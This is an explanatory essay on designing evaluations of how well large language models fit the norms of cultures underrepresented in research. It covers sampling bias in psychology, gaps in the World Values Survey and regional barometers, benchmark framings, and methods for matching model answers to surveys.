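# Building cultural alignment evaluations for cultures underrepresented in published research

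## What a cultural alignment evaluation measures

A cultural alignment evaluation tests how well a large language model's behaviour fits what members of a given community consider appropriate. Large language models are the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Companies release the same few models across most of the world, and researchers have repeatedly found that the models' answers lean towards Western, often American, assumptions. Advice that suits a user in one place can therefore be poor or even hurtful somewhere else.

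Some of the clearest cases involve family life and mental health. Liu, Arnaout and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tailored Emotional LLM-Supporter* that advising a user to cut ties with relatives for the sake of personal happiness may seem offensive or immoral where duty to family weighs heavily. Where mental illness carries a strong stigma, a blunt "seek therapy" may add to a person's shame. They inferred these harms and did not measure them, but their collection includes a Reddit post from someone who could be affected, a 17-year-old from Sudan who had trouble with anger, had ruled out therapy because of the stigma, and thought boxing might help. A reply that only recommended a therapist would not help this person.

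### Culture, values, norms and emotional expression

Scholars have disagreed for more than a century about how to define culture. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) defines it as information that passes between people through behaviour rather than genes. *Culturally Aware and Adapted NLP* (Liu, Gurevych and Korhonen, 2025), a survey of 127 papers on language technology, defines it more fully as the collective ideas, shared language and social practices that emerge from people's interactions and keep changing as those interactions do. Under this fuller definition, a test can only capture a community at one moment, and the community's members need not all agree.

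A value is a belief about what is desirable, which people use as a standard for judging actions, policies and other people. The psychologist Schwartz (2022) distinguishes values, which hold across situations, from norms, which usually concern a specific action or setting. For example, respect for elders is a value, and standing up when a grandmother enters the room is a norm. Two communities can share this value but have completely different norms, so a model that represents a community's values accurately can still give its members bad advice about what to do.

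Norms are a group's shared rules about what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden in different situations. Examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy include rules against theft and promise-breaking, and rules on how close to stand to someone and how loudly to talk. Most of these rules are unwritten, and social pressure keeps them in place. They depend heavily on the setting. For example, laughter that is welcome at a party is out of place at a funeral.

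Communities also have learned rules, which psychologists call "display rules", about whether it is proper to show a given emotion at a given time, in a given place and in given company. People follow them by toning down, exaggerating or masking a feeling. Dzokoto, Osei-Tutu and colleagues (2018), in *Emotion Norms, Display Rules, and Regulation in the Akan Society of Ghana*, found proverbs that restrain the expression of pride. They studied proverbs because people often cannot state such rules when a researcher asks directly. Display rules apply whenever a user tells a model about an exam result or a death in the family.

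### Knowing a custom and acting on it

According to *Culture is Not Trivia* (Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman, 2025), builders in this field usually want a system to know cultural facts and to apply them suitably where they are relevant. A model can know the facts without being able to apply them suitably.

Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, measured the gap between inferring a user's culture and applying it. They wrote conversations in which a user mentions clues to a home country, such as the name of a shop or the format of a phone number, and then asks about a temperature, distance, speed, size or price in a picture. A suitable answer uses that country's units. The models could name the country about 80% of the time after one clue and almost always after two, but they chose the right units much less often. Most of the gap closed,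 especially in larger models, when the researchers told the models to work out the user's background before answering. The models had the knowledge but did not apply it when asked an ordinary question. Most of the models were small or inexpensive, so the gap may be narrower in the strongest systems. But units are an easy case because a country fixes them officially, while etiquette depends on who is present and what has already happened.

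Acting suitably also includes setting a custom aside for someone who does not follow it. *CCBENCH* (Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues, 2026) tests this in health advice. It uses 60 simulated users from six cultures, each with past chats that hint at which norms the user follows and which the user avoids. The researchers put 52 real health questions to five models on each user's behalf. Given the chats, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 accommodated 6.5% of the norms that users followed and respected 51.7% of the ones they avoided. The second figure is only slightly higher than the 47.3% the model scored without the chats, since a model that ignores culture altogether will often suit people who want to be free of a custom. Even when the researchers told GPT-5.2 which norms each user followed, it accommodated only 22.2% of them. Results were especially poor for the Afghan users. The percentages are rough,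 because another language model graded the answers and agreed with human graders on fewer than two thirds of a sample of 50.

### The four parts of an evaluation

Any cultural alignment evaluation needs human reference data, test items, a way of prompting the model and a scoring rule. The following example uses a fictional community and made-up figures to show how these fit together. In this community, a guest who wants food refuses the first two offers and accepts the third. A user visiting a friend's family there writes to a model, "My friend's mother has just offered me a plate of stew. I'm hungry. What should I say?"

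Human reference data are people's answers or judgments, which researchers compare with the model's. Here the builders ask 200 adults in the community what a guest should do at each offer. Of these, 172 expect the guest to refuse the first offer, 160 expect a refusal of the second, and 181 would find a third refusal cold. The builders also learn that no one follows this custom with their brothers and sisters.

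The test items are the situations that the builders put to the model, such as the message about the stew. In one variant of that item, the mother is making her third offer, and in another, the cook is the user's own sister. A model that has only learned "refuse food in this community" will pass the original item but fail the variants.

Prompting is how an evaluation presents an item to the model. The message may name the community or only hint at it, and it may be in English or in the local language. The model may write a free reply or pick from a list. Some researchers add a persona prompt, an instruction to answer as a person from a stated country or group.

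The scoring rule turns the reply into a number. A crude rule for the stew message would give a point to any reply that tells the user to decline warmly twice and then accept. "Say yes, and thank her!" would earn nothing, though it is courteous, and neither would a reply that describes the custom correctly but suggests skipping it to save time. This rule also does not account for the 28 adults who did not expect a refusal at the first offer. A finer rule might give some credit to replies that reflect their view.

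A weakness in one part of the evaluation limits what the result shows. If all 200 adults were students in the capital, a perfect score would show only that the model suits those students.

Taarof, the Persian system of ritual politeness, is a real custom of this kind. *We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) tests models on it with 450 role-play scenes. In one, a boss who is getting coffee offers some to an employee, who should decline at first. In another, an employee has brought a traditional tea to a meeting and offers it to the chief executive, who might give offence by declining. Five models behaved as Iranians would expect in 34% to 42% of the scenes that called for taarof, and in 76% to 93% of those that did not. Native speakers did so in about 82% and 91%. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may well do better. A more lasting result is that replies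 can be polite without meeting Persian expectations. An automatic classifier rated 84.5% of one model's replies as polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7% met those expectations. A test of general politeness would have missed most of the failures.

*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) has the same four parts on a much larger scale. The reference data came from a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated how appropriate everyday behaviour was. The items were 150 scenes, each combining one of 15 behaviours, such as kissing, talking or reading a newspaper, with one of 10 situations. The prompt named a society and asked the model to predict the average rating people there had given. The researchers scored the size of the predicted differences between societies and whether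 the model placed the right societies at the strict and lenient ends. Four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google predicted differences less than half as large as the real ones. Their predictions correlated with the real pattern at only 0.23 to 0.33 on average, where 1 would be a perfect match.

That study has a model predict survey results, so it tests what the model can report about norms when asked, not how it would help someone, such as by advising a hungry guest.

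### How test designers have framed culture

*Hire Your Anthropologist!* (AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) examines 20 benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers run on many models, and identifies four ways they frame culture.

The first is culture as knowledge, meaning the facts, traditions and symbols that a model can recall. BLEnD tests this with questions about daily life in 16 regions, such as which dishes are served at a child's birthday party in Mexico. For the invented community, a question would be how many times a guest refuses. The second is culture as preference, meaning shared attitudes, which designers usually take from surveys or pooled ratings. NormAd tests this by having models judge how acceptable behavior is under the etiquette of 75 countries. For the invented community, a question would be how acceptable it is to take the stew at once.

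Culture as dynamics (the paper's abstract calls it "performance") is what people do with one another in a particular setting, through talk, story and feeling. The user's message from the dinner table fits this framing because the model has to identify which offer this is and who is making it. Culture as bias concerns stereotypes and the harm they do. BBQ, a test built around social groups in the United States, tests for stereotyped answers. A version for the invented community might check whether a model calls its people insincere for refusing food they want.

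Most of the well-known benchmarks rely on knowledge and preference, and AlKhamissi and colleagues recommend using all four framings together. Alignment in the sense of suitable behaviour comes closest to dynamics, though a model can hardly behave well at the table without the facts. They also list six recurring faults of design:

- Designers draw their material from sites such as Reddit, X and Wikipedia, whose users are disproportionately Western, male, urban and at home online.
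- They treat a country as a culture, which hides ethnic, linguistic and religious differences inside its borders.
- They let a handful of annotators, the people who write or label the data, stand for a whole group.
- They squeeze moral judgment into rating scales and yes-or-no answers.
- They assume that a community agrees, take the majority's answer as correct and discard the rest as noise.
- They strip situations of the history, tone and relationships that people would use to judge them.

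AlKhamissi and colleagues carefully read a hand-picked sample, and they do not present their list as a representative count. One entry, CoCo-LM, is a method for training models, not a test. In a wider survey, *Incorporating Diverse Perspectives in Cultural Alignment*, Wu, Chin and colleagues (2025) reviewed 105 benchmarks and found that 97.1% took a majority-focused approach, which supports AlKhamissi and colleagues on the question of disagreement. The complaint about rating scales is harder to act on, because scales let researchers compare thousands of answers across dozens of societies, and a builder who gives them up loses that comparison.

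### What "underrepresented" means

A culture is underrepresented when published cross-cultural research contains little or no usable data about it, whatever the size of its population. A people of tens of millions can be underrepresented while a small community that researchers have visited for decades is not.

The Akan, the largest ethnic group in Ghana, are one example. Dzokoto and colleagues note that most research on culture and emotion regulation has compared East with West, and they cite a 33-country study of emotional expression that included two African countries, Nigeria and Zimbabwe. Coverage can also differ by subject within one society. Gohari Sadr and colleagues drew 30 types of taarof from 15 academic and cultural references, but found no benchmark that covered the custom. For many communities, a builder will find no benchmark, no survey and little literature, and so will have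 no human reference data to compare a model with. The CCBENCH framework lets users in this situation make up personas from scratch, which produces test items but no evidence that anyone in the community would recognise the norms in them.

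## Which cultures published research covers and which it leaves out

Most human reference data come from psychology studies and large opinion surveys, and both cover some parts of the world far better than others. In *The weirdest people in the world?*, Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) called psychology's usual participants WEIRD, short for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic. They argued that researchers study these people too much and that the results often don't hold elsewhere. Thalmayer, Toscanelli and Arnett (2020) recount some of the evidence in *The Neglected 95% Revisited*. Americans were the most easily fooled of 16 groups shown the same visual illusion, which psychologists had assumed worked on adults in general. Americans also cared most about fairness among 23 groups that played the same games about sharing money.

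### Where psychology's participants come from

Arnett's *The neglected 95%* (2008) examined six leading journals of the American Psychological Association. From 2003 to 2007, about 96% of their samples came from the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and Western Europe, which together had about 12% of the world's population. Thalmayer and colleagues repeated the count for 3,447 articles published in the same journals from 2014 to 2018. The American share had fallen a little, but European samples accounted for almost all of the change.

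In *WEIRD but Also Inconsistent*, Petrutiu, Birney and colleagues (2026) did a similar analysis of five British Psychological Society journals. They coded 1,293 samples from 661 papers and classed 67.6% of the samples as Western, a category that includes the United States but not Eastern Europe. The table regroups their figures to match the American count.

| Where the samples came from | Six American journals, 2003–2007 | Six American journals, 2014–2018 | Five British journals, 2021–2023 |
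|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 68% | 62% | 17.7% |
| Europe and other English-speaking countries | 27% | 31% | 54.3% |
| Asia | 3% | 4% | 9.9% |
| Latin America | 1% or less | 1% or less | 1.7% |
| Middle East | 1% or less | 1% or less | 1.4% |
| Africa | 1% or less | 1% or less | 1.2% |
| Country not stated | (inferred from the authors) | (inferred from the authors) | 13.1% |

The columns do not show a steady trend, because British journals publish more British samples. The two teams also differed in how they handled papers that did not give the participants' country. Thalmayer and colleagues usually assumed it was the authors' own, while Petrutiu and colleagues recorded it as unspecified. Without the unspecified samples, the Western share in the British journals rises to about 78%.

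The American percentages may also be too low. Thalmayer and colleagues counted each country once per article, so an article with six American studies and one German study counted as half American. When they counted every sample in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* separately, the American share rose from 60% to 74%.

Research on children has a similar pattern. An essay from the Association for Psychological Science, *Global Science Requires Greater Equity, Diversity, and Cultural Precision*, maps where 3 million participants in studies from five developmental journals lived. In both 2011 and 2021, most samples came from the United States, followed by Western Europe, Australia and China, while Africa, the Middle East and Russia were largely missing.

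*WEIRD-Confucian Comparisons* (Krys, de Almeida and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest count, covering 1,466,019 scientific abstracts and, separately, 60 large cross-cultural projects in psychology. The projects contained 2,668 samples and more than 3.7 million participants from 153 countries. Societies in the Pacific Islands, the Caribbean, Middle Africa and Central Asia were almost absent, and formerly communist countries outside the European Union were also underrepresented. The project data matter most for building a cultural test, since large cross-cultural projects are the obvious source of reference data. They also show that a long list of countries can mislead, because a single sample is enough to include a country, although the average is about 17 per country.

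Thalmayer and colleagues point out that there are hundreds of psychology journals outside the leading group, such as the *South African Journal of Psychology*. As a rough check, they searched a large database of psychology publications for Africa, Asia, Latin America, South America and the Middle East. Only 6% of 763,780 articles from 2014 to 2018 matched, compared with 5% of articles from 2003 to 2007. The search would have missed articles whose local authors saw no need to name their own region, but it suggests that the shortage extends well beyond a few prestigious journals.

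### East Asia as a stand-in for everywhere else

Krys and colleagues found a second bias. Researchers who wanted to look beyond WEIRD societies turned mainly to Confucian East Asia, including China, Japan and South Korea, because these societies have strong scientific infrastructure. Many then drew conclusions about "non-WEIRD" cultures in general from these findings. The British figures fit this account. China alone supplied 88 of the 128 Asian samples that Petrutiu and colleagues counted, while Latin America, the Middle East and Africa together supplied 55.

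Krys, Vignoles and colleagues (2023), in *Outside the "cultural binary"*, explain that cultural psychologists often treat three contrasts as if they were the same: West and East, individualism and collectivism, and independent and interdependent selves. People with independent selves see themselves mainly as separate individuals, while people with interdependent selves see themselves mainly through their ties to others. Latin American societies don't fit this pattern, because they value collectivism at least as strongly as Confucian societies do but foster independent selves.

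An evaluation builder with no data on Paraguay might use Japanese data because both societies are labelled "collectivist". The test could then penalise a model for encouraging a Paraguayan user to state their wishes plainly at a family meeting, even if most Paraguayans would consider this good advice.

The researchers who coined "WEIRD" warned against treating all non-WEIRD cultures as one group. The entry on the term in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science compares this to discovering penguins and then calling every other animal a "non-penguin", which would put cobras and robins in the same group. Someone who knows only that a community is non-WEIRD knows almost nothing about what its members find appropriate.

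Country labels can also hide cultural differences, since people within one country can differ as much as people in different countries, according to the Association for Psychological Science essay.

### The World Values Survey

Opinion surveys reach many countries that psychologists rarely study. The best known is the World Values Survey, which began in 1981 and interviews people about their beliefs roughly every five years. Researchers who compare language models with human values often use its data.

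The World Values Survey's seven completed waves cover 120 societies with 94.5% of the world's population, according to *Tracking the Pulse of the People*, Alexander's report on a South African survey project funded in 2022. That percentage includes the whole population of every society that has taken part in any wave since 1981, so it does not show which communities within a society were surveyed or how recently.

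The target population is everyone aged 18 or over who lives in a private household, whatever their nationality or language. National teams aim for the equivalent of a simple random sample of 1,200 people, or 1,000 in countries with fewer than 2 million inhabitants. Large and diverse countries such as Brazil and China need at least 1,500.

Wave 7, from 2017 to 2022, is the latest complete wave and covers 66 countries and territories. GESIS's *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset*, from a German social science archive, combines it with the European Values Study, a partner survey. The combined file has 156,658 interviews from 92 countries and territories, but some regions are nearly absent:

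- Sub-Saharan Africa has only Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe. Ghana is missing, so the file contains no national sample that would include the Akan in their home country.
- Middle Africa, the region that includes Cameroon and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, has no country at all.
- The Caribbean has only Puerto Rico.
- The Pacific Islands have no country such as Fiji or Papua New Guinea.

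Research on political trust and religion covers Central Asia much better than psychological research does, and includes Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan. Someone building an evaluation for Kazakh culture would therefore find plenty of evidence on those two topics but little psychological research.

### Communities missing from surveyed countries

A national survey can leave out communities within the country. National teams must translate the World Values Survey questionnaire only into languages that at least 15% of the population speaks. In Wave 7, interviewers in India used only Hindi, so people who spoke only Tamil could not take part in their own language. Interviewers in Guatemala, Peru and Bolivia used only Spanish, although all three countries have large Indigenous populations. Other teams used far more languages, including seven in the Philippines.

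A community's small size is another obstacle. If a community makes up 2% of a country, a random sample of 1,200 people will include about 24 of its members. If half of them approve of something, the true figure for the community could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 70%. That range is too wide to grade a model against, and splitting the 24 people by age or sex would widen it further.

National survey samples may leave out regions with small populations. According to WVS Indonesia's *The World Values Survey*, a national sample must cover at least 95% of the population, but teams may exclude regions with less than 1% to 3% of it for practical reasons. The South Korean team left out Jeju, an island with its own traditional language, because less than 1% of the country's population lives there. The Indonesian sample for the new wave has 2,306 people from 18 provinces, none of them in Papua,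 Maluku or Aceh. Such a sample can represent Indonesia fairly as a whole but contain nothing about how Papuans treat a guest. Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025), in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, describe the survey as a measure of a country's mainstream views.

### What the questions leave out

Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia list how many Wave 7 questions cover each theme. There are 49 on trust and membership of organisations, 45 on social values and stereotypes, 36 on political participation, 25 on political systems, 21 on security and 12 on religion. Another 23 concern "ethical values and norms", but these are mostly about whether acts such as tax evasion or divorce can ever be justified. No theme covers table manners, greetings, gifts, condolences or how openly to show anger.

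These omissions make sense for a survey meant to track social and political change, but they leave a builder without the material needed to evaluate everyday conversation. A model could match a country's views on divorce perfectly and still write a bad condolence message. The 90-society survey used in Eriksson and colleagues' study of everyday norms is a rare exception, because it covered ordinary behaviour such as talking and kissing.

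Surveys about feelings also tend not to cover norms. Gallup's *State of the World's Emotional Health Report* (2026) uses surveys of adults in 97 countries to study emotional wellbeing. Such data can show how many people are sad or worried, but not whether it is proper to tell an uncle about it.

### The newest wave

Wave 8 of the World Values Survey began in January 2024 in Canada and Thailand. The World Values Survey (2025) set a goal of more than 80 countries and called for new partners, particularly researchers in Central America, sub-Saharan Africa, South-East Asia and the Middle East. The call dated the wave 2024 to 2026, but Alexander expects it to finish by the end of 2028. The European partner survey began interviews in December 2025, with other countries following during 2026, according to the European Values Study's *Survey 2026*.

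The wave may fill some gaps. South Africa, which was not in Wave 7, now has a sample of 4,000 people, interviewed in seven languages in late 2024. The questionnaire has more than 200 questions, but Alexander's list of its topics again includes nothing on etiquette or how people express emotion.

Coverage depends heavily on funding, because each national survey's lead researchers must raise the money for its interviews. The Policy Institute at King's reports that a British team received £1 million from a public research council. The South African survey relied on a Swedish grant. Countries where nobody can find a funder are likely to remain uncovered.

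In the new wave, national leaders may add up to 40 questions of their own and do not have to live in the country. A builder who joined a national team early enough could put questions about local norms to a full national sample for much less than a separate survey would cost. The 15% language rule and the small numbers of respondents from minority communities would still limit the results.

### Regional barometers

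Regional barometers, such as the Afrobarometer, the Arab Barometer and the Asian Barometer, are repeated opinion surveys that each cover one part of the world. They generally interview national samples of adults, and they cover some countries that the World Values Survey misses. Stellenbosch University's *Afrobarometer History* lists 12 countries in the first Afrobarometer round. Ten of them, including Ghana, Mali, Tanzania and Zambia, are absent from Wave 7 of the World Values Survey.

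The barometers are hard to combine with each other or with the World Values Survey. Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia decided against using them because the surveys differ in question wording, sampling and timing. These differences are a serious problem for a comparison of 50 countries, but not for a test about Ghana alone, where the larger problem is subject matter. Barometers deal mainly with democracy, government and the economy, so the Afrobarometer can help a builder describe Ghanaians' political attitudes but offers little on how to refuse an invitation.

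### Four kinds of gap

A builder who searches all this material for one community may find no data, old data, data from only students or online panels, or data gathered with questions written elsewhere. Each problem affects an evaluation differently.

Without data on a community, there is nothing to compare the model with. The builder may use answers from a neighbouring country or a regional average instead, but the test then measures how well the model suits the neighbours. More often, the builder leaves the community out. An average score across 60 or 90 societies can then look global even though the model fails people in the societies left out.

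Old data can make a test reward outdated advice and penalise a model for describing how people behave now. Bolivia's Wave 7 interviews ended in March 2017, and Ukraine's ended in August 2020, about a year and a half before Russia's full-scale invasion. Zambia is in the IHSN Survey Catalog's file of World Values Survey interviews from 1981 to 2008 but not in Wave 7, so its answers in that file are at least 18 years old. Age probably matters more for some subjects than others, because war can change views on security within weeks, while rules about greeting elders are likely to change more slowly. But without newer evidence, a test builder cannot tell which answers still hold.

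Data from students or online panels describe only part of a community. Thalmayer and colleagues found that students made up 39% of the American samples and 54% of those from other countries in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* between 2014 and 2018. Another 35% of all the journal's samples came from Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website where people do small tasks for pay. Petrutiu and colleagues cite evidence that people on such sites tend to be younger, more educated, more liberal and less religious than others in their countries.

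A test based on these groups may overstate how well a model performs, because young, educated internet users also write much of the text used to train models. In the invented community where guests refuse food twice, students in the capital might have given up the custom. A model whose advice was always to accept at once would then score well, but a user who followed that advice at a grandmother's house could cause offence.

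The gap that is hardest to notice comes from using questions devised elsewhere, because the data can still be recent, plentiful and from a good sample. Cross-cultural psychologists call imported questions "etic" and questions that start from local ideas "emic". Translated questions let researchers compare countries directly, but Thalmayer and colleagues note that they reveal little else about the country they are brought to. *Psychology's WEIRD Problems* argues that the field is WEIRD in its theories and methods as well as its participants, so recruiting more varied participants does not close the gap by itself.

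The encyclopedia entry on WEIRD gives two examples. In the first, psychologists had sorted moral concerns into five types, including care, fairness and loyalty. Work in Iran suggested a sixth, *qeirat*, which roughly means honour. It did not appear in a WEIRD sample even when the researchers looked for it, and a survey limited to the original five types would have missed it in Iran too. The second is a study of personality among people who forage and farm in the Bolivian Amazon. Psychologists usually describe personality with five broad traits, but two traits fitted these people's answers better, and neither resembled any of the five.

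A model can get full marks on imported questions while knowing nothing about the norms people in the community care about most. A test for Iran that covers only trust, religion and politics would not reveal that a model fails at taarof, the Iranian custom of ritual politeness. Adding more respondents would not help, since they would all answer the same questions.

Published research can leave several gaps in its coverage of one community. For Guatemalans who speak mainly K'iche', a Mayan language, the latest World Values Survey data come from interviews conducted in Spanish in 2019 and 2020 with an international questionnaire. Evaluation builders who record each source's age, sample, language and question origins will know which parts they can reuse. Here, the data might provide background on religion and family values, but they could not serve as a standard for everyday manners.

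### Ethnography and local-language scholarship

Anthropologists, historians or linguists may have written a great deal about a culture even if psychologists have published nothing on it. Anthropologists often use ethnography, which means spending a long time in a community, watching what people do and asking them about it. Counts of psychology samples mostly leave out this work. Petrutiu and colleagues, for example, screened 910 papers and removed 249 that did not use quantitative methods.

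Local scholars may also have published in regional journals or in languages that foreign researchers do not read. The Association for Psychological Science essay gives several reasons why such work is hard to publish in major journals. English editing can be expensive, and reviewers often ask authors to add a comparison group from a heavily studied country such as the United States. Some authors are told to present their findings as cultural commentary. Before concluding that no research exists, a builder should search regional journals and university libraries with the help of someone who reads the language.

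These sources are most useful for working out what to ask. Ethnographies often record details that surveys miss, such as local names for a custom, who is exempt from it and what happens to someone who breaks it. Gohari Sadr and colleagues based their taarof scenes on academic and cultural writing. Proverbs, such as those of the Akan, can also suggest questions. The encyclopedia entry reports an argument that researchers of any background can learn to find questions in ethnography and historical works.

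Ethnographies and proverbs are much weaker as a standard for grading. An ethnography may describe one village several decades ago and be written by an outsider who spoke mostly to men or local leaders. Proverbs record what people thought worth repeating, which may differ from what they do. Neither usually shows what share of the community agrees with the views it records. Thalmayer and colleagues add that purely local studies can make an idea seem unique when it closely resembles one found elsewhere.

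In the invented community, a book from 1985 might describe how guests in a mountain village refuse food twice and accept the third offer. That description would be enough to write the message about the stew and draft a survey question. But to learn how many adults now expect the first refusal, or whether people in the capital still follow the custom, the builder has to ask people who live there today.

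## Testing models against existing surveys, and what this cannot do for missing cultures

Researchers usually test a model's cultural alignment by giving it questions from an existing survey and comparing its answers with the ones people gave. *Break the Checkbox* (Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou, 2025) found more than 20 studies from 2023 and 2024 that did this with multiple-choice questions from the World Values Survey or from Hofstede's questionnaire, which scores countries on six cultural dimensions such as individualism. The method is cheap because it requires no new human data, and it covers dozens of countries at once. It has also exposed failures in models. But it depends on people's survey answers, and few or none exist for underrepresented communities.

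### How survey matching works

The researcher first chooses survey questions and summarises how people answered them. In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) picked questions with a clear side for and against, on subjects such as work, family, religion and security. For each question, they gave each country a "value polarity score", the share of its respondents who took the "for" side, weighted to represent the population. If 80% of a country's adults say religion is important to them, the score is 0.80. A list of these scores, or a vector, represents the country's values.

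The researcher then prompts the model, either leaving the country out, naming it or assigning a persona. Kabir and colleagues, for example, had models answer as a married, highly educated man of 52 from Berlin, Dhaka or New York. A prompt without a country tests which people the model resembles by default, while one that specifies a country tests how well the model can describe that country's people. Rystrøm and colleagues named no country, because real users rarely state their nationality, and used the language of the prompt as the clue.

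The model's answers must then take the same form as the human data. A single "agree" from a model is hard to compare with a population in which 60% agree. Rystrøm and colleagues therefore asked models to imagine surveying ten random people and write down the replies. A second model labelled each reply as for or against, and the share in favour became the first model's value polarity score. Other researchers sample hundreds of separate answers, or ask the model what percentage of people would choose each option.

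Finally, the researcher computes how far apart the two vectors are. A common measure is the Euclidean distance, which is the ordinary straight-line distance extended to any number of questions:

d = √[(m₁ − c₁)² + (m₂ − c₂)² + … + (mₙ − cₙ)²]

Here m₁ is the model's score on the first question, c₁ is the community's, and n is the number of questions. The table gives made-up scores for the community where guests refuse food twice, for a model, and for a second country.

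| Share of people who agree | Community | Model | Second country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion is important in my life | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Divorce can be justified | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Children should learn obedience | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

The model is 0.2 away from the community on every question, so the distance is √(0.04 + 0.04 + 0.04), or about 0.35. It is 0.1 away from the second country on each, so that distance is about 0.17. By this measure the model fits the second country better.

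Rystrøm and colleagues instead used a rank correlation, which measures only whether the model ranks the questions by popularity in the same order as people do. In the example, that correlation is 0.5 with both places, so it would not show that the model is closer to one of them. Two researchers with the same answers can therefore reach different conclusions by choosing different measures.

Kabir and colleagues compared single answers using two scores. The "hard" score counts exact matches, while the "soft" score also gives partial credit for near misses. If the survey answer is 8 on a ten-point scale and the model answers 6, the model is off by two steps out of a possible nine, so its soft score is 1 − 2/9, or about 0.78.

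The distance between a model's answers and a country's survey results means little without something to compare it with. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models' answers for all countries clustered near the middle of almost every scale. A model that answers this way will look well aligned with any country whose people hold average views, even if its answers reflect no information about them.

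### What the method has found

In *Which Humans?* (2023), Atari, Xue and colleagues compared one of OpenAI's GPT models with 94,278 people in 65 nations. They asked the model World Values Survey questions without naming a country and sampled 1,000 answers to each question. The model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States and Uruguay, and furthest from those of people in Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. Across the 49 nations for which they had a measure of cultural distance from the United States, the model resembled a nation's people less as that distance increased, with a correlation of −0.70.

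The resemblance also rose steeply with national wealth and human development (0.85 for each), so this study can't separate the effect of culture from the effects of money or internet access. It describes an old model's default answers, so it doesn't show what a model can do when someone asks about Ethiopia.

*Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (Zewail, Figueroa, Graham and Atari, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, March 2026) did name the countries. Its human data came from 90,802 people in 48 countries, who rated statements about six moral concerns: care, equality, proportionality (rewards that match merit), loyalty, authority and purity. The researchers adjusted the data to match each country's mix of ages and sexes. They then asked several versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o how the average person in each country would rate the same statements. They asked each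 question ten times, producing 103,680 answers, and calculated a Euclidean distance across the six concerns.

The models overestimated how much people in the United States, Canada and Australia cared about morality overall, and underestimated this for people in Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. They also underestimated concern for purity in most countries. In *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*, a report on the study, Dolan (2026) writes that the gaps between the models and people were largest for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa.

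Prompting in English does not explain the errors. The researchers surveyed another 4,666 people in nine countries in local languages, prompted the models in those languages, and found the same underestimation. A different moral questionnaire covering 63 countries gave a similar pattern. However, the main human sample came from the internet, so it may overrepresent educated and well-connected people, and the GPT models are several generations old.

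#### Fluency and cultural fit

A model that speaks a community's language well may still match its members' values poorly. Rystrøm and colleagues compared language skills with the match to local values in three of Google's Gemma models and three OpenAI models, using English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese. The Gemma models with better language skills matched local values better in all four languages. Among the OpenAI models, this held only in English, and in Dutch the more capable models matched local values less well. When prompted in Dutch, five of the six models were closer to American values than to Dutch ones, but when prompted in Portuguese, none were closer to American values than to those of Portugal and Brazil.

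The consistency of a model's answers predicted its cultural fit better than its language ability did. The researchers asked the same questions with varied prompts, and the models' answers changed much more than survey results would between samples from the same country. Some apparent gains in cultural fit may therefore come from steadier answers rather than a better understanding of the culture. The best match with people was only about 0.4, where 1 would be perfect.

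Models built for a particular country can have the same problem. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2026) tested six models trained for Indian languages and six general ones, partly on 94 opinion questions that Indians and Americans answer differently. An average American respondent was a better guide to Indian values than any of the Indian models. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) compared ten Chinese models with ten American ones and found that American values persisted in the Chinese models. A model could therefore write perfect K'iche' and still give K'iche' speakers advice better suited to Americans.

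### How much the format changes the score

A cultural alignment score should describe the model, so it should not change much with small changes in how the researcher asks. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested this on five leading models of the time with 180 opinion questions. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for the number of an option instead of its text. These changes often moved a model's answers by more than people's answers typically vary from one country to another (a standard deviation of 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1).

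Kabir and colleagues saw a similar effect with Bangladesh. GPT-4o gave the same answer as the survey on 80% of questions in the usual format. When they reversed the scale so that 10 meant "never justifiable" instead of "always justifiable", agreement fell to 40%. The test had only ten questions, so this was a drop of four matching answers, but many published scores use the same ten.

The answer options can also create a finding. An earlier study forced models to choose between saving lives in different countries, and reported that GPT-4o valued some nationalities more than others. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison with 11 countries. GPT-4o again ranked the countries when there was no neutral option, but chose "no preference" every time when there was one.

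Other evidence suggests that part of the instability comes from demanding a single answer. A 2026 study by Liu, Kaneko and Chu asked models to state a full distribution of answers. Changing the wording of the prompt had little effect, with correlations above 0.96 between the two sets of distributions. A correlation would not reveal a shift that moved every answer by the same amount, but these results are still much steadier than those of Khan and colleagues. Khan and colleagues recommend that researchers register their methods in advance and actively look for formats that overturn a result, but they do not conclude that survey matching is worthless.

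### Countries that change

Newer models do well on the basic version of the test. In September 2026, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (*Accurate in space, unreliable in time*) tested Qwen3.6-Plus, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.6 Flash on 40 countries. They used ten World Values Survey questions that political scientists combine into a two-dimensional map. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from a focus on survival to a focus on self-expression.

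Each model estimated what share of a country's people would choose each answer, and these estimates were placed on the map. On average, the models' positions were 0.15 to 0.24 units from the country's latest surveyed position. Countries are on average 0.40 units from the centre of the map, so the estimates clearly reflected some information about each country. When the prompt named no country, the average distance was 0.49 to 0.62 units.

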